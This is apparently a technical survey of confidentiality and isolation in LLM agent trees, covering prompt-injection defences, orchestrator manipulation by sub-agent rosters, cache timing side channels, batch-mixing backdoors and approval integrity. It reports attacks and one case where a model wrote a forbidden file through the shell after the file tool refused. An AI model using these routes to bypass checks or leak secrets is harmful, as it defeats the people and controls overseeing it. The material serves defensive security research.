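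Real errors are unlikely to be independent. If the model got either all 500 decisions right or all of them wrong, the chance of any failure would be 1%. The actual chance of at least one accidental error depends on how such errors cluster, which the average rate does not show.

An attacker can do much better than chance. Suppose 1% of the possible wordings of a forbidden request get past the model every time. An attacker with access to the same model can try wordings at random and will find one that works after about 100 attempts on average, then reuse it at will. A measured error rate of 1% on ordinary requests would therefore not limit the error rate under attack. One success is enough, because the firm cannot undo the disclosure once the supplier learns the board's top price.

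Christodorescu and colleagues recommend correcting a model's decisions with outside information that does not depend on a model. Their example is SkillFence, which uses a person's browsing history and installed apps to catch a voice assistant's misunderstandings. In a tree, the firm's grid can provide this outside information.

### Choosing sub-agents by name

A router may also have to choose who answers a question. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) studies how far this choice depends on the names the router sees. Its benchmark, TrustFork, has 1,890 tasks in which an orchestrator, a model that delegates work, can call on four sub-agents. One sub-agent has a harmful goal, such as carrying out an attack hidden in a software add-on, and the other three serve the user. In most versions of a task, the orchestrator sees a roster that lists which model each sub-agent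 is, how capable it is, or whether it belongs to the orchestrator's own model family. The benchmark can alter these entries without changing the models behind them.

The team tested eight orchestrators in 16 combinations with three harnesses and obtained 27,826 valid runs. Reversing the family labels, so that an outside model appeared to belong to the orchestrator's family, nearly tripled how often the orchestrator obtained the harmful response. Requiring the orchestrator to consult all four sub-agents did not solve the problem, since a safer response was available in 84.0% of tasks but decided the outcome in only 25.0%.

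When another sub-agent contradicted the harmful one, the orchestrator still acted on the harmful advice in an average of 72.0% of cases across the 16 systems, with a range of 48.0% to 100%. Mao and colleagues count only 760 runs, less than 3% of the total, in which the harmful sub-agent kept its authority after a contradiction, so the rates for single systems may be based on few runs. A language model also did the scoring. On 96 runs that experts labelled too, its agreement with them on this measure was 0.72, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

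If the firm's router picked a model service for S2 from a roster, an attacker who could edit the roster might get the memo sent to a service of their choice without having to search for a clever wording. The roster would therefore be in the TCB for the memo's confidentiality. Mao and colleagues tried three defences, and hiding the identities helped most consistently. Requiring the orchestrator to verify advice before acting helped only when the harness returned enough evidence. For a document as sensitive as the memo, the firm can fix the service in advance.

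The sender names attached to answers also need protection from forgery. Li and colleagues had sub-agents write a false sender's name into their own reports. Claude Code and Gemini CLI formatted the reports so that the false name could not pass for a real label. Codex CLI inserted the report unchanged under a plain-text label, so the forged label was indistinguishable from a real one. Li and colleagues did not test whether the forgery fooled the parent model.

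### Planning before exposure

Hostile text cannot influence a model that has not read it, so several designs have a model write the plan before any untrusted text arrives, then have ordinary code carry it out. R-ask already works this way, since it writes all its questions before any step opens a document.

The software developer Simon Willison proposed the simplest version, the dual-LLM pattern. CaMeL follows this pattern, using a privileged model to plan and a quarantined model to read the untrusted data. The quarantined model cannot send an email, even if a web page it reads contains instructions to do so.

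The pattern controls which actions happen, but an attacker may still influence the values in them, such as an account number that the quarantined model reads from a page. CaMeL and another design, FIDES, therefore combine the pattern with labels. According to Garby and colleagues, FIDES has a noninterference theorem for one fixed agent loop with any set of tools, while CaMeL allows more varied programs but has no comparable theorem. FIDES deliberately does not track secrets that affect only which action the agent takes. It also has an option to let through its checks yes-or-no values and choices from short lists, because they can carry little information. Its designers left that option off in their own tests.

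*ACE* (Abstract-Concrete-Execute), by Li, Mallick and colleagues, deals with hostile text in tool descriptions. The attacker controls one or more of the apps on a user's device, including their descriptions. An earlier defence, IsolateGPT, ran every app in isolation but had a model read the results so far and choose the next app. The team showed that a malicious app could disrupt or hijack that choice through its output, or manipulate the planning through its description.

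ACE separates the work into three stages. If a user asks it to email a file, a model first writes an abstract plan from the request alone, using generic tools such as "file reader" and "email sender". The system then matches each generic tool to an installed app and checks the complete plan against rules about where information may go. Finally, ordinary code runs the plan, with barriers between the apps. An app with a misleading description might still be chosen for the plan, but the description cannot add steps. ACE blocked every attack in two standard prompt-injection benchmarks and scored above 80% on a test of tool use.

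Planning first keeps the attacker from influencing the planner, but the planner can still make mistakes. If its plan can grant access to documents and no code checks those grants, the planner remains in the TCB for access. Its errors are then accidental, though, so the error rate the firm measures on ordinary requests is again a reasonable guide to how often it will fail.

A plan can also return control to the attacker. When Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL with its policies off, one task was to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The privileged model wrote a program with a branch for every tool, so the program would carry out whatever instructions the file contained. An attacker who controlled the file could then control the agent, even though the privileged model had never read the file.

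### Results on the AgentDojo banking tasks

Garby and colleagues measured the benefits and drawbacks of these designs on the 16 banking tasks in AgentDojo. They used nine attacks, each of which plants an instruction in data that the agent may read. They ran every task three times without an attack, for 48 runs, and three times with each attack, for 432 runs. They compared CaMeL with their own agent, Randori, which is written in LLMbda and always has its label checks on. The table gives the results without attacks when both systems used GPT-5.2.

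| System | Tasks completed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Randori | 36 of 48 (75.0%) | 56.1% to 93.9% |
| CaMeL, policies off | 32 of 48 (66.7%) | 43.3% to 90.1% |
| CaMeL, policies on | 18 of 48 (37.5%) | 10.9% to 64.1% |

The intervals are wide because three attempts at the same task are not independent, so the sample is the 16 tasks rather than the individual runs. They show no clear difference between Randori and CaMeL without policies. Even the intervals for Randori and CaMeL with policies overlap slightly. This overlap does not rule out a real difference, because both systems attempted the same tasks and a second model, MiMo-v2.5, gave a similar result. With that model, Randori completed 31 runs and CaMeL with policies completed 18.

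The comparison does not isolate the effect of the enforcement method. Randori implements only some of CaMeL's policies, and its plans are allowed to endorse untrusted data. When the team removed this permission, completed runs fell from 36 to 30 with the model Qwen3.7-plus and from 31 to 26 with MiMo-v2.5. Some tasks require an agent to act on the contents of a file, which is impossible if the agent must treat every file as untrusted.

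Endorsement also accounts for Randori's only failures under attack, 2 in 1,296 runs across three models. Both occurred with GPT-5.2 on the same task and attack. The user had asked the agent to make a payment described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. The plan endorsed whatever the file contained, so the checks allowed the attacker's payment. Without endorsement the checks blocked the attack, but they would also have blocked the genuine payment.

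Two failures in 1,296 runs is weaker evidence for the label checks than it seems. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack needed a tool that the plan would not normally include, so planning first was usually enough to defeat it. Only the other 47 combinations really test the checks. With two of the models, Randori resisted all 141 of these attacks, but with so few combinations, the 95% confidence interval for its true resistance rate extends down to 92.4%. AgentDojo also dates from 2024, so nobody designed its attacks to exploit Randori's weaknesses.

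### Does enforcement have to be deterministic?

*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (Bhattarai and Vu, 2026) argues that a model cannot be the part that enforces a security rule. Before a processor runs the contents of memory as a program, it checks a permission that those contents cannot change. A language model, however, receives its instructions and any untrusted text as one stream of tokens, and an attacker can type the same markers meant to separate them. Even a perfectly aligned model could not verify where a sentence came from, because its input contains no unforgeable record of the source.

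From this they derive a theorem that an attacker has a non-zero chance of fooling any learned method of separating instructions from data. The proof is only a sketch, and a chance of one in a billion would satisfy the theorem. The argument rules out a guarantee like seL4's, which holds for every input, but it does not show how often a well-trained model would fail or how much work an attacker would need to do.

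Their alternative, the Trinity Defense Architecture, lets a model propose actions from a finite list, while ordinary code allows or refuses each one according to fixed rules and labels. For example, if the latest input is untrusted, a rule could bar the agent from reading anything confidential until a user confirms. They report no tests of such a system, but their targets are that it never carries out a forbidden action, wrongly blocks less than 5% of harmless ones, and reduces task success by less than 10%. The AgentDojo results suggest that the last target is hard to meet. CaMeL's policies reduced task success by 29 percentage points with GPT-5.2, and removing endorsement from Randori reduced it by 10 to 13 points with the other two models.

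*Ring-0 by Default* illustrates how a model can get around a rule enforced by one tool by using another tool that doesn't enforce it. Gemini CLI's file tool refuses to write outside the project's folder, but its shell, which runs general commands, has no such check in the most permissive mode. In all five runs with a real model, the model wrote the forbidden file through the shell, in four of them after the file tool had refused.

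Li and colleagues also examined the model judges that Claude Code and Codex CLI can use to approve actions. When the judge's reply was malformed or never arrived, both agents blocked the action in all ten combinations tested. The judges approved 44 of the 45 harmless actions that reached them. But the design has a weakness: both judges read text written by the agent under review, and Codex CLI stores its judge's verdict in a file that the agent can change. The team did not try to trick the judges into approving anything harmful, so the experiments don't measure how often an attack would succeed.

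One argument for using models as judges is that fixed rules prevent agents from doing some useful tasks. Christodorescu and colleagues explain that the developer of a phone app knows what the app is for and can list its permissions in advance. An agent instead gets a sentence such as "comment on GitLab issue 745 that we're done", and the system has to infer that the agent may write in one comment box and nowhere else. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the permissions have to change, perhaps after the agent has read untrusted text. Some instructions that the agent finds while working are also useful. For example, if issue 745 depends on another issue, a good summary may need to cover both.

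The KAIROS tests suggest that a model's judgment can recover much of the lost work. Letting a model decide the doubtful cases roughly doubled the number of tasks completed, with no measurable loss of security. The tests used a fixed set of attacks, so they do not show how the model would fare against an attacker who searched for its errors.

A model that behaves well in one harness may also behave badly in another. Li and colleagues gave the same model a task that could lead it to contact an internal server. It did so in all five runs in Codex CLI and one of five in Gemini CLI, but never tried to in Claude Code. They attribute the difference to the instructions and tools each product gives the model. A firm that tested a model in one harness would have to retest after changing either the model or the harness.

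Bhattarai and Vu reply that every useful system restricts its agent somehow, and that explicit restrictions are better than ones a model has to infer. They concede that no program can decide in general whether a sequence of actions is safe. The code in their design therefore enforces only the rules people have written, and they accept that it will sometimes block legitimate work. They also limit their claim to unauthorised actions. If a user is allowed to send emails, their design does not stop the agent from sending a harmful one.

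For the firm's tree, the two positions conflict less than they seem to. S3 has no legitimate use for the memo, so a fixed rule can block access to it without hindering S3's work, and the firm can fill in all 18 squares of its grid before the run. A model could still choose which of S3's permitted documents to open, as long as code blocked anything outside the grid. But no fixed rule can determine whether a payment request in a trusted file is genuine, so a person or a model has to judge.

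The conflict is worse for a tree that discovers its documents as it runs, because nobody can fill in the grid in advance. The designer can write broad rules and give up the tasks that need exceptions, or let a model grant exceptions and accept that it will sometimes make mistakes, which an attacker can try to exploit.

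## What must be assumed about the model servers and people who answer the questions?

The tree theorem allows a step to produce any output, but it assumes that the output depends only on the step's context and fresh random draws. No harness can enforce this, because the answer comes from a company's server or a person, and either may be influenced by something else.

Some outside influences don't break the proof. If strangers' requests slow a server down or slightly alter its answers, the firm can count these effects among the random draws, as long as they would be equally likely whichever memo the board had written. The proof fails when the memo changes how a server or a person handles S3's question. That can easily happen in the firm's tree, since S2 and S3 may use the same server within seconds of each other, or the same employee on the same morning.

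### How one server answers many requests

A language model reads a context as tokens. For each token it computes a set of numbers, called keys and values, which it uses when it processes later tokens. The server stores these numbers in a KV cache. It processes the prompt first, then writes the answer one token at a time. Writing a single answer leaves much of a graphics processor (GPU) idle, so the server computes the next token for many requests in a batch. Requests join the batch as they arrive and leave it as they finish.

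The server can save more work when two prompts begin with the same text. A token's keys and values depend only on that token and the ones before it, so the server can reuse them for any later prompt with the same beginning. This is called prompt caching or prefix caching.

In exact arithmetic, neither technique would change an answer. On real servers, other requests can affect how soon an answer arrives, how the server rounds its calculations and, with some models, what the answer contains.

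### Prompt caches and response times

A cached prompt gets a faster response, so anyone who shares the cache can test whether somebody else has recently sent a prompt with a particular beginning. Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 commercial providers in September and October 2024. One account, acting as the victim, sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters. A second account sent a prompt with the same first 95% and measured the time to the first token of the response. It also timed new prompts for comparison. The team collected 250 timings of each kind and set a threshold at which chance would produce a false alarm at most once in 100 million tests.

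They detected caching at eight providers. At seven of these, including OpenAI and Microsoft Azure, at least one model had a cache that all customers shared. The team warned the providers before publishing, and at least five made changes. OpenAI had by then corrected its fault, which affected a model that turns text into lists of numbers, not a chat model.

This leak lets an attacker confirm a guess but does not reveal text directly. To find the board's top price, an attacker would have to send S2's exact context up to the price, followed by each possible figure in turn, and see which prompt got the fastest response. Each guess would also enter the cache, which spoils any repeat of the measurement. Gu and colleagues could not reliably detect a single extra cached token, though they think attacks would be easier on documents that follow a known template. Other researchers have gone further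 with software they could configure themselves. According to *Governing the KV Cache* (2026), an attack called PromptPeek reconstructed prompts token by token on vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for running models, when the cache stored tokens singly rather than in blocks.

Gu and colleagues recommend a separate cache for each user. That protects customers from one another, but it doesn't isolate S2 from S3, because both belong to the same customer. A cache shared within an organisation raises the same problem, since employees could test for prompts that their chief executive had sent. Gu and colleagues suggest that a company could register separate organisations for groups of staff who should not learn about each other's prompts. The firm could likewise put S2 and S3 in separate accounts.

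*Mirage* (2026) points out that separate caches give up the savings from prompts with the same beginning. The firm can keep most of those savings by giving each side of a boundary its own cache, rather than each step, because S1, S1a and S1b all read the public accounts and can safely share one. A provider could also delay its responses to cached prompts so that they take as long as responses to uncached ones. It would still save computing time, but its customers would wait longer.

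A gateway that forwards requests from many customers to many providers can undo the separation. If it uses one account for all its customers, a provider that keeps a separate cache for each account will treat them as one customer. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) investigates whether this happens at OpenRouter, a large gateway.

The firm's tree could leak through a cache even if nobody sent test prompts. A longer memo takes up more of the cache and may push out the standard instructions at the start of S3's context. If that happens, S3 starts more slowly and its request reaches the supplier's server later. The seL4 proofs do not cover a similar channel through processor caches.

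### Answers that vary with the load

Computers round the results of additions, so the order of the additions matters. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0 because rounding removes the 0.1, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. On a server, the order often depends on how many requests are in the batch. *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) gives an example from working code, in which the batch size determines how many parts the GPU splits a calculation into before combining the results.

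The differences are tiny, but they can change which token the model chooses next when two have nearly equal scores. The rest of the answer may then differ too. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes asking a large open model the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times. The model always chose the highest-scoring token, with no random draws, yet it gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

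No text passed between requests in this experiment. Thinking Machines attributes the variation to batch size, which depends on how busy the server is. The memo can also affect batch size. If S2 and S3 run at the same time and the memo makes S2's answer longer, S2 stays in the batch longer and may change a word in S3's answer. On a busy public server, the effects of other customers' requests would probably mask this one. A private server handles only the firm's requests, so renting one for the whole tree could make S2's influence on S3 easier to detect.

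Thinking Machines removed the variation by rewriting the GPU programs so that they always add numbers in the same order. All 1,000 answers were then identical. In a separate speed test, an improved version of these programs took 42 seconds to finish a batch of work that normally took 26.

The cache also affects rounding, because a server that reuses part of a prompt processes fewer tokens in one pass. A fixed order for batches of different sizes is therefore not enough. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) examines this effect by sending requests one at a time, so each is alone in its batch. S3's answer could depend on which requests the server handled earlier, even if the server was idle when S3's question arrived.

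### A server with a proof

*Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) precisely defines what it means to assume that a server is deterministic. For each token of an answer, it records the model's scores for every possible next token and the token the model chose. The definition compares the records of two requests that have the same prompt and the same starting state for the random draws, and that are handled at different times by servers with the same configuration. The server is deterministic if the two records always match bit for bit up to the length of the shorter one, whatever other requests each server was handling and whatever its cache held.

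vLLM and SGLang both have special modes meant to prevent variation. Qin and colleagues tested two versions of each. With the model Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four versions matched in all 784 comparisons. With Gemma 3 4B, all four had mismatches when the team changed the batch, the way the server divided up the prompt, or the contents of the cache. For changes to the batch, the best version matched in 256 of 296 comparisons. These tests are stricter than comparing words, since two sets of scores can differ slightly and still lead to the same answer.

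The team's own server program, Vosti, passed all 5,488 comparisons across seven models and has a machine-checked proof. The main part of the proof is a rule that every cache entry must equal the value the server would get by processing the same text with an empty cache. The team proved that each server action preserves this rule. For instance, Vosti uses hashes to look for reusable text but then compares the tokens, so it cannot confuse two different prompts that have the same hash. A second tool checks that the GPU programs perform the same operations in the same order for a request, whatever else is in the batch.

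The proof covers what the server writes but not when it writes it. The definition deliberately leaves out the time a request spends waiting, so a deterministic server could still reveal a cached prompt through its response time. The definition also does not require correct answers. Qin and colleagues point out that a server that always returned zeros would satisfy it.

Vosti's guarantee also depends on the compiler, the GPU and parts of its own checking tools working correctly. It covers only one configuration, so the answer may differ on another type of GPU. In its developers' tests, Vosti generated tokens 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's special modes, but more slowly than the ordinary modes that most providers would compare it with.

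### Models that mix requests

Küchler, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation*, show that a model itself can pass content between requests processed in the same batch. They changed a model's list of operations so that it copied data from one place in the batch to another. The change has no effect until a request contains a secret trigger. One version then gives the attacker a copy of another user's answer, and a second replaces that user's answer with text the attacker controls.

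Neither version reveals the victim's question. A third version adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the model repeats the question in its answer. With the adjustment in the best place, this worked in 88% to 100% of tests, depending on the model and the wording. The attacker has to alter the model before somebody installs it. Küchler and colleagues consider this most likely when third parties convert and redistribute models, so the attack matters to a firm that downloads a model for its own server.

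They also wrote a program that checks for such mixing, which is another use of noninterference. The program numbers each request in the batch, then follows every value through the model and records the smallest and largest request numbers that could have influenced it. It records only these two because storing the full list of influences would be slow for a large batch. A value that depends only on request 2 has the record (2, 2). If the model adds it to a value from request 5, the result has the record (2, 5), and the two different numbers show that the model has mixed requests. The model passes if every value in each answer has only the number of the request it answers.

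The team ran the check on 1,680 published model files. It proved 361 free of mixing, found mixing in 269, and reached neither result for the rest. The mixing in those 269 occurs without a planted backdoor. To save memory, these models convert numbers to a coarser scale based on the smallest and largest values in the entire batch, so an extreme value in one request changes the rounding in all the others. Küchler and colleagues think this would be hard to exploit.

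Each proof covers only the input sizes that the team checked, so a backdoor could activate at another size. The proofs also assume that the server, the compiler and the cache handling are correct, and they leave out timing. Vosti's proof covers some of these gaps, but none of these works combines it with the other proofs for a single system.

Researchers have found some of these faults in real services or published software and built others to show what an attacker could do.

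| Fault | Found or built? | What passes between requests |
|---|---|---|
| Caches shared by all customers (Gu and colleagues) | Found at seven providers in 2024 | Response time |
| Answers that vary with the load (Thinking Machines) | Found in ordinary server software | Small changes in rounding, sometimes different words |
| A number scale shared by the batch (Küchler and colleagues) | Found in 269 published model files | Small changes in rounding |
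| Prompt recovery with PromptPeek (*Governing the KV Cache*) | Attack built by researchers | The text of a prompt |
| Copying between places in a batch (Küchler and colleagues) | Backdoor built by researchers | The text of an answer or question |

The firm can deal with all five by giving S2 and S3 separate dedicated servers, which share no batch or cache. It is cheaper to run S3 alone on one server, restart the server to clear its memory, and then run S2. The restart prevents the supplier's page from affecting S2 through the cache, and running S3 first prevents the memo from affecting S3.

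### Shared weights, provider memory and training

S2 and S3 can use the same model, and so the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training), without breaking isolation within a run. The weights do not change while the model answers questions, so they do not depend on which memo the board wrote. In the theorem, S2 and S3 then have the same function *f*.

Shared weights can make an existing channel more useful. People who want to communicate through the timing of requests must first agree on a code, but two copies of one model may arrive at the same code independently because they reason in the same way. A designer estimating how much information a channel carries should therefore not subtract anything for the difficulty of agreeing on a code.

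Provider memory is a more direct threat, because some services save facts from one conversation and add them to later ones. If the firm runs S2 and S3 under one account with this feature on, the provider may add a note about the memo to S3's prompt after the context assembler has finished. The assembler's record of S3's context would still look correct. The part of the provider's system that adds text to prompts is therefore in the TCB, and the firm needs a service that adds nothing, or only fixed text. The provider's logs, like the firm's own, cannot affect S3's context unless a later request draws on them.

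Training on logs can carry information from one run of the tree into later runs. Suppose the provider, or the firm itself, trains the next version of the model on transcripts from this month's runs. S2's transcript contains the memo, so the new weights depend on it. When S3 runs next month, its function *f* therefore depends on the memo, even if its context contains nothing from the memo. The theorem compares runs in which *f* is the same, so it doesn't apply.

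This is awkward for a project like Ought's, which set out to collect such transcripts for training. A designer who wants both training and isolation can train separate models for the two sides of a boundary, leave out every transcript that the memo could have influenced, or use a training method that limits how much any one document can change the weights. In the firm's tree, leaving out only S2's transcript is not enough, because R's final recommendation also depends on the memo.

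### What hardware attestation adds

So far the firm has had to take the provider's word for which software answers its questions. Hardware attestation gives the firm evidence of which software is running. Some processors compute a hash of the software as they load it and sign the hash with a key that the manufacturer controls or has certified. The firm checks the signature, compares the hash with the one it expects, and only then sends its question, encrypted so that only the protected software can read it. These processors also encrypt the software's memory or block access to it, which keeps out the provider's staff and the rest of the machine.

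Attestation could connect Vosti's proof to a particular server. Without it, the firm may know that Vosti is deterministic but not that the provider is running Vosti. The hash has to cover the main program, the compiled GPU programs, the settings and the model file. If it left out the model file, the provider could install a model with one of Küchler's backdoors and the hash would still match.

The signature identifies the software, but a faulty program also has a valid hash. Küchler and colleagues note that their attack might bypass such hardware's protection when several parties' requests share a batch, since the mixing happens inside the protected area. The firm must also still trust the manufacturer, its signing keys and the chip's design. Attestation doesn't conceal response times, and it can't make a provider delete text that the attested software has already sent elsewhere. It therefore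 narrows the software the firm must trust from everything the provider might run to one specified program, which somebody still has to check.

### Workers who answer questions

A person can remember things that are not in the context the harness provides. If an employee answers S2's question in the morning and S3's in the afternoon, S3's answer may depend on the memo even though the assembler worked correctly. In the theorem's terms, the output is now *f*(context, memory, draws), and the memo can reach S3 through memory.

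Ought tried to make memory unnecessary by giving people small tasks. Its experiments included Relay Programming, in which people collaborated on mathematical programming puzzles, and a study published in 2020 in which participants evaluated structured arguments about movie reviews. Ought describes people's contributions as "mostly context-free" and the tasks as mostly independent. That is sensible for an experiment in problem-solving, but an isolation guarantee must hold in every case, and workers may remember earlier questions even when they don't need to.

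Workers can also talk to each other. Gray, Suri and colleagues used interviews, surveys, fieldwork and data from four platforms where people do small online tasks for pay in *The Crowd is a Collaborative Network* (2016). They found that many of the workers helped each other with administrative work, shared information about well-paid tasks and reliable employers, and kept each other company, although employers often imagined them as isolated. This cooperation wasn't malicious, but a worker who recommends the firm's tasks to a friend may well describe the one she has just done, and the harness has no record of the conversation.

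More recently, workers have begun to pass questions to language models. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West, 2023) estimated that between 33% and 46% of workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk used a model for a summarising task. A follow-up by the same researchers and other colleagues, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, estimated about 30% when workers had no instructions about using models. Asking workers not to use a model and disabling copy and paste cut the rate by about half. These estimates come from one kind of task and from the first year after ChatGPT's release, so they are a poor guide to the rate today. They do show that a guarantee cannot rely on asking workers to work alone.

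A worker who uses a chatbot adds an unlisted step to the tree. If the person at S2 pastes in the memo, the chatbot's provider receives it. Workers at S2 and S3 who have never met may also share a chatbot account, with its memory and cache.

Using a new worker for each question prevents workers from carrying over what they remember from other questions in the tree. The firm's tree has eight steps when R and S1 each count as two, so each run would need eight people, and a tree with hundreds of questions would soon use up the trained staff. Assigning each person permanently to one side of a boundary requires fewer people. The number of groups needed depends on whether the firm uses the tree once or repeatedly.

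For a single run, two people are enough to keep the memo away from S3 and the supplier's page away from S2. One can write the sub-questions, answer S2 and write the recommendation, while the other answers S3. This fails over repeated runs because the first person remembers the old memo when writing S3's next question, so the firm then needs four groups.

| Group | What its members may have seen in earlier runs | Why they cannot join another group |
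|---|---|---|
| R-ask | Neither the memo nor the web page | Their questions reach both S2 and S3 |
| S2 | The memo | They could reveal it in S3's answer or in a question to S3 |
| S3 | The web page | It could affect their answer to S2 or a question to S2 |
| R-answer | Material from both | They could carry either document to the other side |

Members of any group can handle S1 and its sub-questions, since those answers go only to R's final step. But nobody may use the final step's output to brief the R-ask group for the next run. A manager who circulates the last recommendation "for background" carries the memo from one run to the next, as does a provider that trains on transcripts.

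These groups protect the guarantee only if their members do not communicate, so the guarantee depends partly on how they behave. Separate offices, locked-down computers and screens without copy and paste make communication harder, but two colleagues can still meet and talk.

### Approvers and the trusted path

Some harnesses ask a person for permission before a sensitive step, such as giving S3 an extra document or sending R's recommendation to the outside adviser. The approver is in the TCB for whatever they approve. If the approver makes a mistake, the harness will carry it out.

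The approver also depends on whoever describes the decision. Programming agents often ask the user before running a risky command, but they also write the description that the user sees. An attacker who has taken over an agent can describe a harmful command as a change to the editor's settings. *What You Approve Is What Executes* (Weng, 2026) proposes a property called consent integrity, which has four conditions, to prevent this.

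- A trusted program produces the description from the action itself, not from the agent's account of it.

- The description includes every fact that matters for security, such as where the action would send data, even if the agent has disguised the command.

- The person sees the description and replies through a trusted path, a channel that the agent can't write on, cover up or answer.

- The approval applies only to that exact action. If the agent substitutes another one afterwards, the system refuses it.

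The idea comes from digital signatures and banking. A hardware wallet for digital money has its own small screen, so a virus on the owner's computer cannot change the payment details shown there. A terminal window lacks this protection if the agent also writes to it. Weng considers approval on a separate device the strongest form of trusted path.

Computer commands are harder to display than payments because a command can contain encoded text that obscures its purpose or call a program that nobody can read. No tool can interpret every command correctly. Weng therefore asks only that the system label any action it can't interpret as impossible to inspect and never present it as safe.

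Weng's prototype, about 500 lines of Python, produces the descriptions and ties each approval to a hash of the action. It takes the trusted path as given and assumes that the agent has no other way to act. On 1,330 commands from a public catalogue of ways to abuse ordinary Unix tools, it gave an explicit warning for 405 and labelled 792 as impossible to inspect. It let the other 133 (10.0%) through without a prompt, all of which used tools on its list of trusted programs. With a shorter list, the prototype would catch more of them, but it already labelled 87.0% of 28,798 normal commands as impossible to inspect, and a user who sees that warning all day will probably stop reading it.

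The prototype flagged all 22 attacks in a smaller set. But Weng wrote both the attacks and the program, and advises readers to rely on the 10.0% figure instead.

A tree has an advantage here because its harness performs only a few kinds of action. "Give the confidential memo to S3" is one square of the grid, and ordinary code can display it exactly without interpreting a command. The difficulty returns when the approver has to judge a text. The harness can show R's recommendation word for word and send that exact text to the adviser, but it can't show that the first letters of the sentences spell out the board's top price. Weng's property guarantees that the display is accurate, but not that the person understands it.

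An approver can also leak information. If the same manager reads the memo and later decides whether S3 may have another document, the decision may depend on the memo. Each yes or no can carry one bit, and the time the manager takes to reply can carry more. The firm should therefore assign each approver to one side of the boundary, as it does with workers.

### The author of the policy

A worker at S1a is outside the TCB for the memo's secrecy, and a tree with no approvals has no approvers to trust. But every tree needs someone to write its access policy, and that person must be trusted. The firm's grid has 18 squares, each of which allows or denies access, so there are 2¹⁸, or 262,144, possible policies. The harness will enforce any of them. Only a person who knows what the documents are for can tell that the board's memo does not belong in S3's row.

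Whether the provider saves memories, trains on transcripts, or shares a cache across the firm's account may depend on settings that an administrator chose months earlier for some other purpose. The isolation guarantee depends on these settings, so the author has to treat each one as part of the policy, along with the grid.

In systems that write their own code, it may be unclear who the author is. Garby and colleagues treat isolation in LLMbda as a policy that a program expresses, not as a fixed feature of the system, so a programmer who writes the whole program is the author. If a language model writes part of the program and can decide when to clear a conversation or endorse a value, the model is also an author, with a model's error rates.

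No technique removes the author from the TCB, because a guarantee has to refer to some statement of what is allowed. The firm can still make mistakes easier to notice. A small program can work out the grid's consequences and list them in plain terms, such as "the memo can influence S2 and the final recommendation". A second person who has not seen the grid can then compare the list with what the board asked for. This would catch a memo attached to S3, but not a file saved under the wrong name.

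The author should also fill in the grid from the documents' names and purposes, before seeing what they contain. The theorem compares two runs with different memos and the same grid, so it doesn't cover a grid that depends on the memo. If the author reads in the memo that the price limit is high, and so gives S3 an extra document to look for expensive risks, the supplier might infer something from S3's new line of questions.

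## How small can the trusted part be made, and can it be verified?

Anderson's third requirement was that a reference monitor be small enough for complete analysis and testing. Most agent harnesses are far from meeting it. They let agents write tools, run commands and remember past work, and each feature adds software that has to work correctly. The firm's tree needs few of these features, so its harness could be small enough to verify. The harness would still run on an ordinary operating system and call a model that nobody has verified.

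### What current harnesses list as trusted

Three systems from 2026 come with explicit lists of what their designers trust. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a runtime for agents that write their own tools, start child agents and save their state. *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes an operating system for agents that checks their identity, the text they receive, their memory and their actions. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) monitors programming agents that run shell commands.

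| System | What the designers trust |
|---|---|
| Agent libOS | The runtime's managers and the code that connects them, plug-in modules, outside services and the policies for them, the Python interpreter, the storage backend, the host operating system, whoever issues permissions, and the person who approves requests |
| AgentKernel | A remote registry of agents' identities, the local kernel with its security checks, three adapters, cryptographic functions, and the part of the operating system that restricts what programs may ask it to do |
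| Tether | The host's kernel, the software that traces commands, a temporary file system, a network proxy, the code that infers what each command did, and Lean's proof checker, compiler and runtime |

The TCB of Agent libOS grows with the features an operator uses. If the operator turns on the graphical interface, it also includes the Electron software that the interface runs on and everyone who supplies code to it. Each plug-in module adds more Python code. An administrator who can open the database directly can alter its records, so Zhang counts that person as trusted too.

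Agent libOS keeps language models outside this list. An agent's output, or a tool the agent wrote, can request an action but cannot authorise one. An optional classifier may veto certain automatic approvals or ask for a person's review, but it cannot grant a permission that the fixed rules withhold. The one exception to the usual order of checks is a local, read-only inspection of a Git repository, which runs before the ordinary permission check. By Anderson's reasoning about suspended checks, the inspection code belongs in the TCB, and Zhang does treat it as trusted. Tests of the full runtime found no unauthorised effects in 119 cases and no wrongful refusals in another 119. These results are encouraging, but they don't rule out failures in untested cases.

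In AgentKernel, an agent can reach the model, its tools and its stored data only through three narrow adapters. Zou and colleagues warn that this does not make the TCB small, because the TCB still contains everything behind the adapters. That includes a language model that judges whether incoming text is hostile, and another that judges, in doubtful cases, whether an action fits the user's goal.

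Some guarantees depend on these models more than others. Before a tool runs, AgentKernel computes a list of the files and network addresses the tool may use, and the operating system enforces the list. Keeping the tool within its list therefore doesn't depend on a model's judgment, though whether the list is right for the task may. The tool gets only the permissions that the developer, the operator and the current situation all allow, so a mistaken model cannot grant anything the developer or the operator has ruled out.

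AgentKernel labels each item in its memory according to only those passages that support it, because the memory would soon be useless if one untrusted web page made everything in a session untrusted. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could write text that blurs the boundaries between passages and produces labels that are too lenient. In the firm's case, a remark based on both the memo and the public accounts might receive the label of the accounts alone. The code that traces each item to its sources is therefore in the TCB for the memo's secrecy. Zou and colleagues have left formal verification to later work.

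### What line counts leave out

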